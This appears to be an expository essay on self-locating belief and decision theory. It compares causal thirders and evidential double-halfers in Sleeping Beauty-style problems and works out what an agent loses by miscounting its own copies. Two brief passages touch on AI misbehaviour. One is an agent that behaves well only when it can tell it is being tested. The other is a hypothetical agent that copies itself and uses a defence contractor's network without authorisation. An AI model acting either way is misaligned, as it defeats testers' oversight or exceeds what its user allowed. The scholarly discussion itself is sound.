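# When an agent miscounts its own copies: how causal thirders and evidential double-halfers fare

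## The two pairings and why each works when the count is right

Self-locating belief is belief about where, when or who one is, rather than about what the world is like. It is rarely a problem for people, but it becomes one when an agent exists several times over and cannot tell which of its occurrences it is. For example, a program might run from the same code on many machines, someone might restart a system from a saved state, or a sleeper might have forgotten an earlier awakening. An instance is any occasion on which such an agent exists and can act. A run is one complete playing-out of the situation, with all its instances.

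An agent of this kind needs a rule for believing and a rule for choosing. The belief rule tells it what probability it should give each way the run could go, given only that it exists and what it sees. The choice rule tells it whether it should consider only the effects of this one act or treat itself as deciding for every instance in the same position. The two rules have to be chosen together, because a belief rule that earns the most with one choice rule can lose money with the other. Two pairings work, the causal thirder and the evidential double-halfer, and both names come from a puzzle about a coin.

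The puzzle is artificial, but real systems can face situations with the same structure. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) mentions a driving assistant that may not store information about the human it assists, software that many users deploy separately, and an agent that another party simulates before deciding whether to trust it.

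### Sleeping Beauty

Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands Heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands Tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that erases her memory of that day, and wake her again on Tuesday. The awakenings feel exactly alike, and Beauty knows all this in advance. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed Heads?

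Adam Elga (2000) argued that Beauty's credence in Heads should be 1/3. *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony* (Briggs 2009) sets out the argument in two steps. First, Monday-with-Tails and Tuesday-with-Tails belong to the same world and Beauty cannot tell them apart, so she should give them equal credence. Second, if she learns that it is Monday, she should give Monday-with-Heads and Monday-with-Tails equal credence, because the researchers could just as well toss the coin that night, and a fair coin that nobody has tossed yet deserves 1/2. All three possibilities are therefore equal, at 1/3 each. A simpler argument is that over many repetitions, a third of all awakenings follow Heads.

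David Lewis replied in 2001 that the answer is 1/2. He argued that Beauty's credence in heads was 1/2 on Sunday, when she already knew she would wake at least once, so waking has taught her nothing about the coin.

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) used the same situation as an example in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, shortly before it got its name. They worked out both sets of probabilities: 1/3 for each awakening, or 1/2 for the Heads awakening and 1/4 for each of the two Tails awakenings. They did not firmly endorse either.

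Conitzer (2015) points out in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* that "thirder" and "halfer" name methods. The fractions change with the example. If Tails brings n awakenings instead of two, the thirder's credence in Heads is 1/(n+1) and the halfer's is still 1/2. The count is the number of instances in a given world.

Halfers disagree about how Beauty should update when she learns that it is Monday. Lewis has her update in the ordinary way. She drops the 1/4 she had assigned to Tuesday, which leaves 1/2 for Heads and 1/4 for Tails, so her credence in Heads rises to 2/3. A double-halfer keeps it at 1/2. Yamada, in *Beauty, Odds, and Credence*, counts Bostrom, Cozic, Meacham and Pust among the defenders of this position.

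This difference exposes Lewis's halfer to a Dutch book, a set of bets that an agent accepts one by one although together they guarantee a loss. Draper and Pust (2008) constructed one in *Diachronic Dutch books and sleeping beauty*. In a small version, Beauty stakes 75 cents on Tails at even odds on Sunday. On Monday, after learning the day, she stakes a dollar on Heads to win 50 cents, which is a fair bet for someone whose credence in Heads is 2/3. If the coin lands Heads, she loses 75 cents and wins 50. If it lands Tails, she wins 75 cents and loses a dollar. She loses 25 cents overall either way. Neither a thirder nor a double-halfer would have taken the Monday bet.

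The double-halfer gets this immunity by giving up the ordinary rule of conditioning on everything one learns, and Yamada, who favours the position, grants that this departure needs further defence. Briggs defends it by arguing that ordinary conditioning already fails for beliefs about time. Somebody who thinks it is noon and then sees the clock at 12:01 has learned something that the earlier belief ruled out. Briggs therefore has the halfer condition only on what the evidence implies about the world, and "it is Monday" implies nothing about the coin, since Beauty wakes on Monday however the coin lands. This seems a fair reply, but it only removes an objection. At least for someone who has to build or choose an agent, a positive reason for double-halving must come from how the rule performs when the agent uses it to make choices.

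### The two belief rules in general form

The general definitions use a decision tree. Chance determines what happens next at some points, the agent acts at others, and every complete path (a history) ends in a payoff. An information set is a collection of decision points that the agent cannot tell apart. Beauty's three possible awakenings make up one information set. A policy assigns an action, or probabilities for actions, to each information set. It must prescribe the same thing at every point within the set, so Beauty cannot plan to say one thing on Monday and another on Tuesday.

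The best advance policy, called "ex ante optimal" in the literature, is the one with the highest expected payoff as judged before the run begins. Any other policy's loss is how far its expected payoff per run falls below that maximum. Tewolde and colleagues assume that the player always knows the full structure of the tree, and hence the true count. The other results about the two pairings rest on the same assumption.

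Generalized thirding gives the probability that the agent is at a particular decision point h, given that it is somewhere in information set I:

P(at h, given I) = P(h) / F(I)

P(h) is the probability that a run under the agent's policy passes through h. F(I) is the expected number of visits to I in a run, which is the sum of P(h) over all points in I. Each of Beauty's three awakenings has probability 1/2, so F(I) is 3/2, and each awakening gets (1/2)/(3/2) = 1/3. With n awakenings on Tails, F(I) is (n+1)/2, and the Tails awakenings together get n/(n+1). The formula P(h)/F(I) looks like Bayes' rule, but Piccione and Rubinstein warned that the resemblance is only notational, because the denominator can exceed 1. They justified the formula as the share of visits to I, over many runs, that are visits to h.

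Generalized double-halving attaches probabilities to complete histories. For a history z that passes through I at least once,

P(z, given I) = P(z) / R(I)

where R(I) is the chance that the run reaches I at all. A history that never passes through I gets zero. Beauty is certain to wake, so R(I) is 1 and each history keeps its 1/2, whatever n may be. If she learns that it is Monday she is in a different information set, with only the two Monday awakenings in it. She was certain to reach that one as well, and the answer is 1/2 again. So the formula belongs to the double-halfer and not to Lewis.

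Piccione and Rubinstein's article contains both rules, under the names "consistency" and "Z-consistency". Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) credit them with generalized thirding in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* A double-halfer may also divide a history's probability among the instances in it, as Piccione and Rubinstein did to get their two quarters. This division doesn't affect what an evidential chooser decides.

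### The two choice rules

Suppose an agent has been following a policy, finds itself in information set I, and considers departing from the policy. A causal chooser assumes that only this instance departs, because its choice can't affect what the other instances, past or future, do. An evidential chooser assumes that every instance in I departs in the same way. They all have the same information and the same way of deciding, so its own choice is excellent evidence of theirs.

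A causal thirder therefore values an action by summing over the decision points in I. For each point, it multiplies the thirder probability by the payoff it expects from taking the action there and following the policy from then on. An evidential double-halfer first changes the action throughout I, then sums the payoffs of the complete histories that the changed policy produces, weighting each by its double-halfer probability.

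In Tewolde and colleagues' definition, an evidential chooser supposes that her choice applies throughout the current information set and that the old policy stands everywhere else. Without this restriction, an evidential halfer can prefer the worse policy even when all her numbers are right. Conitzer describes one who does so because she also takes her choice as evidence about a second, perfectly symmetrical information set.

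If no run passes through the same information set twice, these disagreements disappear. The expected number of visits then equals the chance of a visit, and the agent has no other instance in the set to decide for. Tewolde and colleagues prove that in such cases the two belief rules coincide, and so do the two choice rules. The pairings differ only in how they treat repetition, so an error about the count is a natural place to look for a difference between them.

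### One bet, four agents

Suppose the coin produces one instance of the agent on Heads and n on Tails, all in the same information set. Each instance chooses Left or Right. Left pays h dollars if the coin landed Heads, Right pays t dollars if it landed Tails, and each pays nothing otherwise. At the end, the experimenters add up the instances' earnings. These payoffs are separate, or "additive" in the literature, meaning that what one instance adds to the total does not depend on what the others do.

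Judged in advance, always choosing Left has an expected value of h/2 and always choosing Right has an expected value of nt/2, so Right is the better policy exactly when nt is greater than h. A dollar per instance on Tails should therefore count n times as much as a dollar on Heads.

A causal thirder includes the count in her credences, which are 1/(n+1) in Heads and n/(n+1) in Tails. She credits herself with one payment, so she compares h/(n+1) with nt/(n+1). The denominators cancel, so she gives Tails the weight n, which is correct. An evidential double-halfer has credence 1/2 in each and includes the count in the consequences of her choice. She reckons that if the coin landed Tails and she goes Right, all n instances go Right, so she compares h/2 with nt/2 and also gives Tails the weight n.

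The other two combinations either leave out the count n or use it twice. A causal halfer compares h/2 with t/2, which gives Tails a weight of 1. An evidential thirder compares h/(n+1) with n/(n+1) times nt, which gives Tails a weight of n squared because n enters both the credence and the payoff.

Conitzer gives numbers that show both mistakes. Suppose Tails produces two instances and Right pays 2. If Left pays 3, the best advance policy is always Right, worth 2 per run compared with 1.50 for always Left. If Left pays 5 (a case Conitzer credits to an anonymous reviewer), always Left is best, worth 2.50 compared with 2. The last two columns of the table list each agent's expected value for its chosen action first.

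| Agent | Credence in Tails | Instances credited with the choice on Tails | Weight of Tails against Heads | Left pays 3 | Left pays 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal thirder | n/(n+1) | 1 | n | Right (4/3 against 1) | Left (5/3 against 4/3) |
| Evidential double-halfer | 1/2 | n | n | Right (2 against 3/2) | Left (5/2 against 2) |
| Causal halfer | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | Left (3/2 against 1), wrong | Left (5/2 against 1) |
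| Evidential thirder | n/(n+1) | n | n² | Right (8/3 against 1) | Right (8/3 against 5/3), wrong |

Each of the two wrong answers costs 50 cents per run, and the cost grows with n. The causal halfer goes wrong whenever h lies between t and nt, and her loss can come close to (n−1)t/2. The evidential thirder goes wrong whenever h lies between nt and n²t, and her loss can come close to n(n−1)t/2. With ten instances on Tails and t at 2 dollars, the causal halfer can lose nearly 9 dollars per run and the evidential thirder nearly 90. The evidential thirder can lose more only because her mistake, counting twice, shows up at higher stakes. Each of them can forgo up to nine tenths of what the best policy would have earned.

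Yamada finds the same pattern in betting odds. If Beauty can bet on Heads at every awakening and there are two awakenings on Tails, she breaks even over many weeks at odds of 2 to 1. A thirder who considers only the single bet requires 2 to 1, and so does a halfer who considers the whole week. A halfer who considers only the single bet requires 1 to 1, and a thirder who considers the whole week requires 4 to 1.

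### Who showed what

The case against the causal halfer came first. Piccione and Rubinstein observed that an agent with the halfer's credences will accept, at every awakening, a bet that wins 1.10 dollars if the coin landed Heads and loses 1 dollar if it landed Tails. On Tails she accepts twice, so she has an even chance of winning 1.10 dollars or losing 2, an expected loss of 45 cents. This counts against the halfer's beliefs only when she also chooses causally, though Piccione and Rubinstein took it to count against the beliefs themselves. An evidential double-halfer takes the second losing bet into account, values accepting at minus 45 cents and declines.

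Christopher Hitchcock turned the expected loss into a certain one in the 2004 article *Beauty and the Bets*. In Briggs's presentation, if we leave out the few cents that make each bet strictly attractive, Beauty accepts a bet on Sunday that wins her 15 dollars on Tails and loses her 15 on Heads. At each awakening she accepts another that wins 10 on Heads and loses 10 on Tails. If the coin lands Heads, she loses 15 and wins 10. If it lands Tails, she wins 15 and loses 10 twice. Either way she loses 5 dollars. Hitchcock has the bookmaker sleep and wake when Beauty does, and forget what she forgets, so that he can't be accused of exploiting knowledge she lacks.

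The causal halfer takes the awakening bet because a half chance of winning 10 balances a half chance of losing 10. The evidential double-halfer refuses because she weighs a half chance of winning 10 against a half chance of losing 20. According to Briggs, Frank Arntzenius had already pointed out this way of avoiding the bet in 2002. The causal thirder also refuses, because she considers Tails twice as likely as Heads.

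Briggs then constructed a matching set of bets that guarantees the evidential thirder a loss. On Sunday she wins 15 dollars on Heads and loses 15 on Tails. At each awakening she loses 20 on Heads and wins 5 on Tails. She wakes once on Heads and twice on Tails, so she ends up down 5 dollars either way (15 − 20 on Heads, −15 + 5 + 5 on Tails). She accepts the awakening bet because she counts the Tails winnings as 10 and also thinks Tails is twice as likely as Heads. The two sound pairings, causal thirder and evidential double-halfer, would both reject it.

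Briggs's proof that the two sound pairings cannot fall into any trap of this kind is more important than either trap. An agent bets at "thirder odds" if she accepts a bet exactly when its expected total payoff is positive. To calculate this total, each possible world's probability (before any weighting for instances) is multiplied by the number of instances in it and by what the bet pays per instance, and the results are added up. Both agents bet at these odds, because the causal thirder already includes the number of instances in her credence and the evidential halfer includes it in her payoff.

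To show that thirder odds are safe from Dutch books, Briggs imagines a second agent who bets once per world, at a payoff scaled up by the expected number of instances. Any Dutch book against the thirder would yield one against this second agent. But the second agent is an ordinary bettor, and an older theorem shows that ordinary bettors who update by conditioning can't be Dutch-booked. The proof assumes that Beauty is certain she bets the same way at indistinguishable awakenings. It also assumes that accepting a bet gives her no evidence about the coin and has no effects besides the stated winnings.

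A guarantee against sure loss is weaker than a guarantee of doing as well as possible. Conitzer proved the stronger guarantee for the causal thirder, provided that Beauty's actions do not affect how many awakenings follow or what she knows at them, and that payoffs are separate. Under those conditions, a causal thirder who does what looks best at each awakening maximises her expected total payoff as judged in advance. A causal halfer sometimes does not, as the case in which Left pays 3 shows.

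The proof starts from the thirder's credence in a particular awakening, which is the probability of the coin result that leads to it, divided by a number that is the same for every awakening in the information set. Her actions can't change that number. So the action with the highest expected payoff at this awakening also has the highest sum, over all awakenings in the set, of probability times payoff. That sum is what the information set contributes to the advance value of the policy. Because payoffs are separate, she can treat each information set on its own, so the theorem also holds when some awakenings look different from others. The halfer divides a fixed credence among all the awakenings a coin result brings, and so gives each too little weight when there are many.

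Abramowitz (2025), in *Sleeping Kelly is a Thirder*, reaches a thirder's answer from a different goal. This Beauty wants her wealth to grow as fast as possible, so she sizes her bets by the Kelly criterion, the standard rule for that purpose. Growth multiplies from bet to bet, so the logarithm of wealth adds. If the coin lands Tails, two losing bets therefore count as two terms, and Tails again gets double weight. Abramowitz adds that a halfer is open to Dutch books, but given Briggs's proof, that can hold only of a halfer who prices each bet separately.

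Yamada thinks the causal thirder reaches the right odds by reasoning that her own theory does not allow, and calls her success a happy mistake. The reasons for calling 2 to 1 fair are that Beauty breaks even over many weeks and that no bookmaker can guarantee that she loses money. Both reasons depend on the total result of several bets, which no single bet causes. A strict causal theorist is supposed to ignore gains and losses that her act does not cause, so she cannot cite them to defend her odds.

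This has some force as a point about justification, but much less for someone deciding before the run which kind of agent to send into it. She may add up whatever she likes, and for her causal thirding is a procedure that returns the right answer, whatever its odds reveal about credence. If *When betting odds and credences come apart* (Bradley and Leitgeb 2006) is right, those odds don't reveal much about credence.

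### Payoffs of any kind

Separate payoffs are a special case, and the result for payoffs in general is weaker, but it still covers both pairings. An agent accepts a policy if, while following it, the agent never reaches an information set where another action looks better. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer call a policy "ratifiable" if a causal chooser accepts it. The best advance policy is always among the policies a causal thirder accepts and among those an evidential double-halfer accepts. Piccione and Rubinstein proved this for causal thirders in 1997. Tewolde and colleagues prove it for both pairings and credit the full result to a 2022 paper by Oesterheld and Conitzer.

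When an evidential double-halfer reaches information set I, any change of action throughout I that looks better to her is also better in advance. Such a change doesn't affect the runs that miss I, and it can't alter R(I), the chance of reaching I. The advance value of a policy is therefore a fixed amount plus R(I) times the value she computes on arrival. So if her policy was already the best one, no change can look better to her on arrival.

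For the causal thirder, suppose we raise a policy's probability of some action by a very small amount at every instance in I. Per unit of added probability, the policy's advance value changes by F(I), the expected number of visits to I, times the value the causal thirder assigns to that action. Cases in which two instances both depart from the old policy contribute only the square of a small amount, so they drop out. If the causal thirder sees a gain in switching from one action to another, then shifting the policy slightly in that direction would raise its advance value, so the policy cannot have been the best. The equation holds because the belief rule has F(I) as its denominator.

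When payoffs are joint, meaning that they depend on what several instances do in combination, an agent may also accept policies that are not the best. The standard example is Piccione and Rubinstein's absentminded driver, who cannot tell one motorway exit from the next. With joint payoffs, the causal thirder accepts every policy that the evidential double-halfer does, and sometimes more. With separate payoffs, under Conitzer's two conditions, the value of an action does not depend on what the other instances do, and both agents accept the best advance policies and no others.

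## What a wrong number of instances costs

The guarantees for both pairings assume that the agent knows how many instances of it exist under each outcome of the coin toss. No published study appears to compare the pairings when the agent has this number wrong, but the published definitions are enough to work out what happens. The first step is to mark every place where the agent's calculation uses this number.

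A causal thirder uses the count in her credence, P(h)/F(I), where F(I) is the expected number of visits. If she miscounts, she includes points that do not exist or leaves out points that do, and she also gets F(I) wrong. Only the error in the points can change her choice, because F(I) divides the value of every available action by the same amount. If she got only F(I) wrong, she would still choose correctly, even if her credences summed to 1.3.

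An evidential double-halfer uses the count of instances when she adds up consequences. Her credence depends only on R(I), the chance that the run reaches I at all, so it is affected by whether a world has any instances but is the same for two as for two hundred.

The payoff figures may also include the number of instances, since a payoff table can list either what one instance earns or what the whole run earns. Suppose Tails brings n instances that earn t each, and someone enters the run's total, nt, as the earnings of a single instance. The causal thirder then multiplies nt by n through her credence, and the evidential double-halfer multiplies it by n in her tally. Both give Tails the weight n² when it should be n.

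An agent that stores its situation as a decision tree may have no explicit count of its instances to check. The count is then the number of decision points on a path that belong to the same information set, and the agent miscounts if its tree has too few or too many of these points.

### The same error leads to the same choice

Briggs showed that causal thirders and evidential double-halfers who count their instances correctly accept a bet exactly when its expected total payoff is positive. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, writes this expected total as the sum of P(W) × N(W) × X(W) over all possible worlds W, where P(W) is the world's unweighted probability, N(W) is the number of instances in it, and X(W) is what the bet pays each instance.

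The two agents still agree if we replace the true count with a believed one. Let M(W) be the number of instances the agent believes W to contain, and v(a, W) what one instance earns there by taking action a. With separate payoffs, the two agents value the action as follows:

Causal thirder: [sum of P(W) × M(W) × v(a, W)] / [sum of P(W) × M(W)]

Evidential double-halfer: [sum of P(W) × M(W) × v(a, W) + c] / R

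Here R is the probability she assigns to the run containing at least one instance in her position, and c is whatever the run earns in other information sets. R, c and the causal thirder's denominator don't depend on a, so both agents rank actions by the same sum and agree on every choice and every tie. This argument doesn't require M(W) to equal N(W). If both agents have the same wrong count, they follow the same policy and have the same loss, so neither pairing is more robust to this error.

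The proof assumes separate payoffs, because otherwise v(a, W) would depend on what the other instances do. It also assumes that the evidential agent treats her choice as evidence only about her own information set. If the instances in a world earn different amounts, each agent sums over the particular instances she believes exist, and the rest of the proof is unchanged.

According to Conitzer, the evidential double-halfer seems to a causal thirder to make two mistakes that happen to cancel. She counts the effects of one act several times over, and she fails to give more probability to worlds with more instances. The mistakes still cancel when the count is wrong. If she believes there are four instances when there are two, she multiplies the consequences by four, but she leaves out of her credence the factor of four that an equally mistaken causal thirder would include.

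Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, reaches the same equivalence using different terms. The halfer follows the self-sampling assumption, reasoning as if she were randomly selected from the observers who actually exist in her world. The thirder follows the self-indication assumption, reasoning as if she were randomly selected from all possible observers. Armstrong notes that an evidential agent with halfer beliefs generally makes the same decisions as a causal agent with thirder beliefs. An agent's choice also depends on how much responsibility she takes for a joint decision, a point from Armstrong's 2012 work.

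Thirder-style belief with divided responsibility matches halfer-style belief with total responsibility. Suppose n instances on Tails jointly earn nt. An agent who takes total responsibility credits herself with all of it, and one who divides responsibility credits herself with 1/n of it. The halfer with total responsibility gives Tails 1 × nt. The thirder with divided responsibility gives it n × nt × 1/n, which is also nt.

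The thirder's version uses the count three times: in the credence, in the joint effect and in the share. Using the same wrong number m throughout does no more harm than using it once, because m × m × 1/m = m. But if the three numbers come from different parts of a system, they may not cancel. With separate payoffs, a causal thirder has no reason to take this risk, since it can credit one act with one payment.

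Armstrong concludes that nobody can work out an agent's beliefs and her decision theory separately by looking at what she does. Miscounting does not help to tell them apart, and it does not favour either side in the philosophical dispute. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026), for example, defends the halfer and argues that causal decision theory does not suit the Sleeping Beauty problem, but protection against a wrong count is not a reason to agree with it.

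### The loss from one bet

Suppose a fair coin produces one instance on Heads and n on Tails. Someone offers every instance the same bet, which wins x dollars if the coin landed Heads and loses 1 dollar if it landed Tails. Always accepting has an expected value of (x − n)/2 dollars per run and always refusing has an expected value of zero, so the best advance policy is to accept exactly when x is greater than n.

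An agent who believes that Tails brings m instances values the bet at (x − m)/(m + 1) if she is a causal thirder and at (x − m)/2 if she is an evidential double-halfer. Both numbers are positive exactly when x is greater than m. So the agent chooses wrongly only when x lies between the believed count and the true one, and then

loss = |x − n| / 2

The loss is zero everywhere else. The believed count determines whether the agent makes a mistake, but the size of the mistake depends on how far the offer is from the true count, which is 2 in the table.

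| Believed count | x | Causal thirder's value | Evidential double-halfer's value | Both choose to | True value of accepting | Loss per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | accept | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | accept | 0.50 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.50 | −0.50 | −1.25 | refuse | −0.25 | 0 |
| 4 | 3.00 | −0.20 | −0.50 | refuse | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 5.00 | 0.20 | 0.50 | accept | 1.50 | 0 |

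An agent who believes there is one instance of her and takes the bet at 1.50 wins 1.50 on Heads and loses 2 on Tails, so she loses an average of 25 cents per run. If she believes there are four and refuses the bet at 3, she forgoes an average gain of 50 cents per run. With this bet, under-counting leads her to accept bets that lose money, while over-counting only makes her miss profitable ones. Someone running the agent on a limited budget may care about this difference even where the expected losses are equal.

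The loss approaches half the gap between the two counts when x lies just on the wrong side of the believed count. An agent who knows she exists counts at least one instance, so she can never lose more than (n − 1)/2 per run by under-counting. Losses from over-counting have no such limit, because an agent might imagine any number of instances.

A miscount costs the agent nothing on most offers in the table, because she can only take the bet or leave it. If she can also choose how much to stake, any miscount costs her something. Suppose the growth-seeking bettor of *Sleeping Kelly* can stake a share of her wealth on Tails at even odds at every awakening. If she believes in m instances on Tails, she maximises her expected growth rate by staking (m − 1)/(m + 1) of her wealth. With a true count of 2, the right share is a third, and her wealth grows by about 8.9 per cent per run, averaged geometrically.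 An agent who believes in three instances stakes half and gets 6.1 per cent, and one who believes in four stakes three fifths and gets 1.2 per cent. One who believes in a single instance stakes nothing, because she thinks she is offered an even bet on a fair coin, and her wealth doesn't grow. Both pairings again choose the same shares, because changes in the logarithm of wealth add up across bets as separate payoffs do.

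### Whether it is worse to count too many or too few

The average loss from a miscount depends on which offers the agent is likely to meet. Suppose first that every x from 0 up to some limit L is equally likely, with L above both the true count n and the believed count m. Plotted against x, the loss forms a triangle whose base is the gap between the counts and whose height is half that gap, so the average loss per run is (m − n)²/(4L). Doubling the true count makes the gap n, while halving it makes the gap n/2, so doubling costs four times as much. With a true count of 2 and offers up to 10 dollars, believing in four instances costs 10 cents per run on average and believing in one costs 2.5 cents.

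Suppose the offer is a ticket that pays 1 dollar on Heads, and that every price from 0 to 1 dollar is equally likely. At price p, always buying has an expected value of [1 − (n + 1)p]/2, so the agent should buy below 1/(n + 1), which is 33⅓ cents if the true count, n, is 2. An agent who believes in one instance buys up to 50 cents, and one who believes in four stops at 20 cents. When either agent chooses wrongly, the expected loss is 1.5 times the gap between the price and 33⅓ cents. The agent who under-counts chooses wrongly over a price range of about 16.7 cents, and the agent who over-counts does so over about 13.3 cents. Averaged over all prices, halving the count costs 0.0208 dollars per run and doubling it costs 0.0133 dollars.

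The ticket is the earlier bet at a different scale. Buying it at price p risks p to win 1 − p, which is the same as winning (1 − p)/p for each dollar at risk. When every price is equally likely, long odds are rarer than before, and the stakes at long odds are smaller. Over-counting makes the agent refuse bets at long odds, so it costs less here than in the earlier bet. For a count of n, halving the count costs ((2n + 1)/(n + 2))² times as much as doubling it. This ratio is about 1.56 when n is 2 and about 3.06 when n is 10, and it approaches 4 as n grows. With many instances, the ticket therefore almost exactly reverses the four-to-one ratio of the first case.

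Armstrong uses a coupon that pays 1 pound on Tails and is offered to the agent at every awakening. An agent who adds up the gains of all her copies should buy it below two thirds of a pound, or below n/(n + 1) pounds if there are n copies. A miscount costs the same as it does with the Heads ticket, because buying a Tails coupon at p is like selling a Heads ticket at 1 − p. But here the agent who over-counts is the one who pays too much. If she thinks there are four copies when there are two, she will pay up to 80 pence, and at 75 pence she loses 12.5 pence per run on average.

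How much a miscount costs an agent also depends on what she is trying to maximise. In the same article, Armstrong considers an agent who cares about the average gain of her copies rather than their total. She buys the coupon below half a pound, however many copies there are, because two copies that each gain the same amount have the same average as one. A wrong count costs her nothing, provided she uses the same number to add up the gains and to divide them. If she also includes other people in her average, the count matters again. As the number of other people grows, the price at which she should stop buying rises from half a pound back towards two thirds of a pound.

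So neither guessing high nor guessing low is always safer. Someone setting the count for an agent should first consider which offers the agent is likely to get and how much is at stake in each. If several counts are plausible, the agent needs a way to combine them, which is a separate problem.

### Where a wrong count could come from

Research on AI agents describes several settings in which one program acts many times without knowing how often. Tewolde and colleagues, in their 2023 paper on computational complexity, mention a system spread over many nodes, where one node lacks information that another has. They also mention a content recommender that runs on many people's phones, each of which acts on its own for a day before contacting the system's operators again. For the recommender, the count is the number of phones that face the same decision that day. An operator who uses the number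 of installations instead will count too many, since some phones will be switched off.

Testing in simulation is another source of repetition. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) models a tester who may simulate an agent up to n times and deploys it only if it behaves well each time. The agent must not be able to tell a test from the real thing, or it could behave well only in tests. In the paper's simplest example, the tester simulates with probability 4/5, and at most twice. If each further test has that same chance, an agent that always behaves well faces its decision 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 = 2.44 times per run on average. An agent that did not know the tester's habits would have to guess this number. The loss formula above does not apply here, because one bad act in a test ends the run and the payoffs are not separate.

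A predictor can make the count uncertain in much the same way. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* describes a case in which the predictor tosses a coin to decide whether to simulate the agent before its real choice. The agent chooses once on Heads and twice on Tails, as Beauty does. If the predictor secretly ran a second simulation on Tails, the agent would believe there were two instances when there were three.

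People may also disagree about what to count. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) ask how the law could identify the AI responsible for a harm. They open with an imaginary case set in 2030. A user lets an AI agent improve a home internet connection, and the agent makes seventeen copies of itself and also calls on other companies' models. Months later, investigators arrive because the network has been using a defence contractor's connection. Some of the smaller agents no longer exist, and nobody can establish which one authorised the connection. Arbel and colleagues ask whether the original and its copies are one agent or eighteen. Systems of this kind already exist, and Arbel and colleagues cite one that can direct up to a hundred sub-agents.

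The loss formula, however, depends on how many times an instance meets this choice with this information, not on whether the law would count one agent or eighteen. In the story, some copies measure the network's speed while others consult an outside service. Copies with different information belong to different information sets, so eighteen is probably too high a count. But if all eighteen faced the bet on Tails and each believed itself to be alone, they would wrongly accept every x between 1 and 18, at a loss of up to 8.50 dollars per run.

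### When the error enters only part of the calculation

The proof of equal choices requires the agent to use the same count throughout. In a real system, one component might estimate probabilities while another works out consequences, and the two might use different counts. Let a be the weight that the agent's credence gives Tails relative to Heads, and b the number of instances whose bets she attributes to her own choice if the coin lands Tails. Tails then has weight a × b in her decision, as in the comparison of four agents above. She accepts the bet when x is greater than a × b, and her loss is given by the same formula, with a × b replacing the believed count.

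For a causal thirder, a is the believed count and b is 1. For an evidential double-halfer, a is 1 and b is the believed count. Both use the count only once, so if it is wrong by some factor, the result is wrong by the same factor. In an agent that mixes the two rules, errors multiply, which can turn a reasonable correction into a new mistake.

Suppose Tails brings four instances, but an evidential double-halfer believes it brings two. She wrongly accepts offers between 2 and 4 and loses up to a dollar per run. An engineer sees in the logs that four fifths of all instances follow Tails and sets her credence in Tails to 4/5. This would be the right correction for a causal thirder, but the evidential double-halfer still multiplies the consequences by two. Since her odds on Tails are now four to one, she gives Tails a weight of eight and refuses good offers between 4 and 8, losing up to 2 dollars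 per run. If all values of x up to some limit above 8 are equally likely, the correction has made her average loss four times as large. The engineer should have corrected the number of instances she multiplies by instead of her credence.

Two partial errors can also cancel. Suppose that on Tails, two servers each run three copies of the agent, all six in the same information set. The agent might count only the two servers when setting its credence in Tails, and treat its choice as settling what the three copies on its own server do. It would then be neither a causal thirder nor an evidential double-halfer, but it would give Tails the correct weight of two times three, or six. If someone then changed only the credence, so that it counted all six copies, the weight would rise to eighteen, and the agent could forgo nearly 6 dollars per run.

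### How a wrong count shows in the records

Two natural ways to score a forecast give different frequencies. As Armstrong points out, one can count the awakenings at which Beauty was right or the trials in which she was right. If Tails leads to two awakenings, it accounts for two thirds of the awakenings but only half of the trials.

The causal thirder's credence is a forecast about instances, so her miscount shows up in a log with one line per instance. If she thinks there are four instances on Tails, she expects 80 per cent of the lines to follow Tails, but about 67 per cent will. If she thinks there is one, she expects 50 per cent.

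The evidential double-halfer correctly expects Tails in half of all runs, however many instances she believes there are. But a wrong count makes her misjudge the payoffs. If she accepts the bet believing that Tails produces one instance, she expects to lose 1 dollar in a Tails run but loses 2.

A tester who scores both agents the same way will therefore misjudge one of them. If the tester scores by run, an evidential double-halfer looks perfectly calibrated even if her count is badly wrong, while a causal thirder with the right count seems to overrate Tails. If the tester scores by instance, the evidential double-halfer seems to underrate Tails even if her count is right. The tester should compare the causal thirder's credence in Tails with the share of instances that are in Tails runs, and the evidential double-halfer's predicted total earnings with each run's actual earnings.

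A miscount is easier to detect when the records are more detailed. An evidential double-halfer who believes in one instance when there are two, and accepts the bet at 1.50, expects to gain 25 cents per run but loses 25 cents on average. If the log gives the total for each run along with the result of the coin, a single Tails run is enough to detect the error. Detection takes longer if the log gives only the running balance. Each run ends at plus 1.50 or minus 2, a standard deviation of 1.75, so it takes about 50 runs before the 50-cent difference between her expected and actual average results is twice the standard error.

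An over-count can go unnoticed for much longer. The agent who believes there are four instances and refuses the bet at 3 expects to earn nothing by refusing, and she earns nothing, so her accounts never show the 50 cents she forgoes per run. Armstrong's coupon pays on Tails, so the agent who refuses it too often is the one who under-counts, and her error doesn't show in her balance.

A good balance is also weak evidence of a right count, because the agent would make the same choice on most offers under either count. Conitzer makes a similar point about roulette. A gambler who thinks red comes up two thirds of the time may win his one spin, but the win doesn't prove that he had the odds right.

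A more direct test is to offer the agent the bet at many values of x, in runs with the same structure, and note the value at which she begins to accept. That value is her believed count, or the product a × b if her calculation mixes two counts. The tester can then compare it with the number of instances that ran. The test works the same way for both pairings, so it cannot show which one the agent uses.

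## Being wrong about whether memory was reset

An agent can know how many times it will wake and still get the count wrong, because the count includes only instances that the agent cannot tell apart. Suppose Beauty wakes twice on Tails but keeps her memory of Monday. On Tuesday she remembers the earlier awakening, so she knows what day it is and that the coin landed Tails, and her two awakenings are in separate information sets. A drug that erased her memory of Monday would put both awakenings in the same set, which would raise the count on Tails from one to two.

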